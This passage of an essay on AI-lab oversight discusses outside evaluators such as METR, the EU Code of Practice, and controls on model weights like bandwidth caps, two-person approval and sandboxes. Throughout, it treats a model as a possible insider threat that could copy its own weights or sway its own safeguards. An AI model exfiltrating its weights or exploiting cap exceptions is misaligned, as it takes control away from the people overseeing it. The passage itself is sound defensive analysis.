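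Anthropic also had an internal reviewer with wide access, a copy of Mythos 5, check the draft of the August report. Its review called the draft largely faithful, but The Next Web reports that it also made three criticisms. The review said that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. It noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, so some tests had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, which the review described as among the most informative.

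A person can check each of these criticisms against the records, as they could with a reported sandbox flaw. The model's general verdict is much weaker evidence because the model has a conflict of interest, and METR would be a better judge of whether the report was faithful.

### Rules for review

Anthropic mostly decides when outsiders review its reports. Under the rules in its August 2026 report, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, may request an external review. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested one. METR's reviews show that outside scrutiny can happen without such a request but can depend on the company's goodwill.

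The governance rules also cover circulating the report inside the company. Staff can catch errors that an outsider would miss. The engineer who runs a cluster knows whether the report describes it correctly, and people who worked on an incident can notice if it is missing. But staff depend on the company for their jobs, and they can't tell the public what the redacted parts contain.

Anthropic widened outside access in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) explains that the team has six people, that they have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis. A reviewer with that access could ask to watch someone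 attempt a forbidden connection.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has more specific security requirements. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to decide which attackers they are defending against, including insiders. They must check the backgrounds of people who could reach unreleased weights, restrict and regularly audit access to the weights, and secure the software that can read them, for example by limiting how fast it can send data out.

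The code also treats the model as a possible insider. Its measures against insider threats include sandboxes to stop a model from copying its own weights elsewhere, and checks for tampering with the training data. This is the right way to view the opening case, where a model had more influence over access to the weights than most employees do.

Still, a company could follow the code without removing the circular trust. For software that can read the weights, the code accepts automated security reviews in place of a human security team, and it doesn't require the automated reviewer to be independent of the model whose weights it protects. Companies can also replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same aims, so somebody has to judge whether the replacements are good enough.

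### Objections to relying on people and outsiders

People can't read all the code, but they can control the limits by reading the changes that affect those limits. Suppose a laboratory merges 10,000 changes a week, and 40 of them affect the bandwidth cap, the list of approvers or the registration of keys. At half an hour per change, people would need 20 hours to read those 40 and 5,000 hours to read all 10,000.

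An ordinary program should pick out the 40 critical changes by checking which files each change touches, so that no model decides what counts as critical. The program would miss a change to a shared library that the approval software uses. Keeping that software small, with few outside libraries, makes such gaps less likely. A small proof checker is preferable for the same reason.

Outside reviewers use AI tools too. Anthropic gave METR free tokens for the November assessment, and METR used them mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. If the model was Claude, part of the outside check relied on the company's own product. This matters less when a person can check the model's work, for example by reading and rerunning a program it wrote to calculate a growth rate. A model's search through thousands of documents is harder to check because, as with filtered alerts, the results don't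 show what it missed. Reviewers could use another company's model for such searches, or read a random sample of the documents the search didn't return.

A company can withdraw the access it gives outside reviewers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks independence and staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. During the November assessment, a member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

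Much of this criticism is fair. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas an AI company can remove its evaluators. METR says it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. It can still make a refusal public, as it did with the dropped check on computing power. This puts some pressure on a company that wants to seem open, but much less on one that doesn't care.

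Legal powers wouldn't solve the whole problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. This is a serious problem for judging a model's intentions but a much smaller one for checking the limits described here, because an auditor can test whether a cap holds at 10 megabits a second or whether one person can approve a request alone. Outside reviewers with limited time might learn more from a week of such tests than from rereading the alignment argument.

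Outsiders also become part of the trusted base. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and systematically probed its systems in May, but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Anthropic gives the embedded team company hardware and a place to work, so less secret material should have to leave the building.

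Slow checks can make a laboratory less secure. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each day of exploiting a publicly known flaw, and a second approver would stop a dangerously faulty repair once in 500 times. If the two kinds of harm are equally bad, waiting a day for the second approver adds ten times as much expected harm as it prevents. Caps on data transfer also cause delays. A laboratory that needs to move a new model to another data centre can't wait the 18.5 days this would take under the cap, so it will make an exception, which an attacker may then try to use.

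A laboratory can avoid much of this burden by making it easier to restrict access than to extend it. One engineer, or even a model, could be allowed to disconnect a machine immediately, since a mistake would usually only interrupt work. Reconnecting it would require two people to use their keys. Each exception to the bandwidth cap could cover one destination and expire automatically after a few hours. Under these rules, the engineer in the opening case would have waited longer for a faster backup, and a second person would have had to ask why another machine needed to reach the weights.
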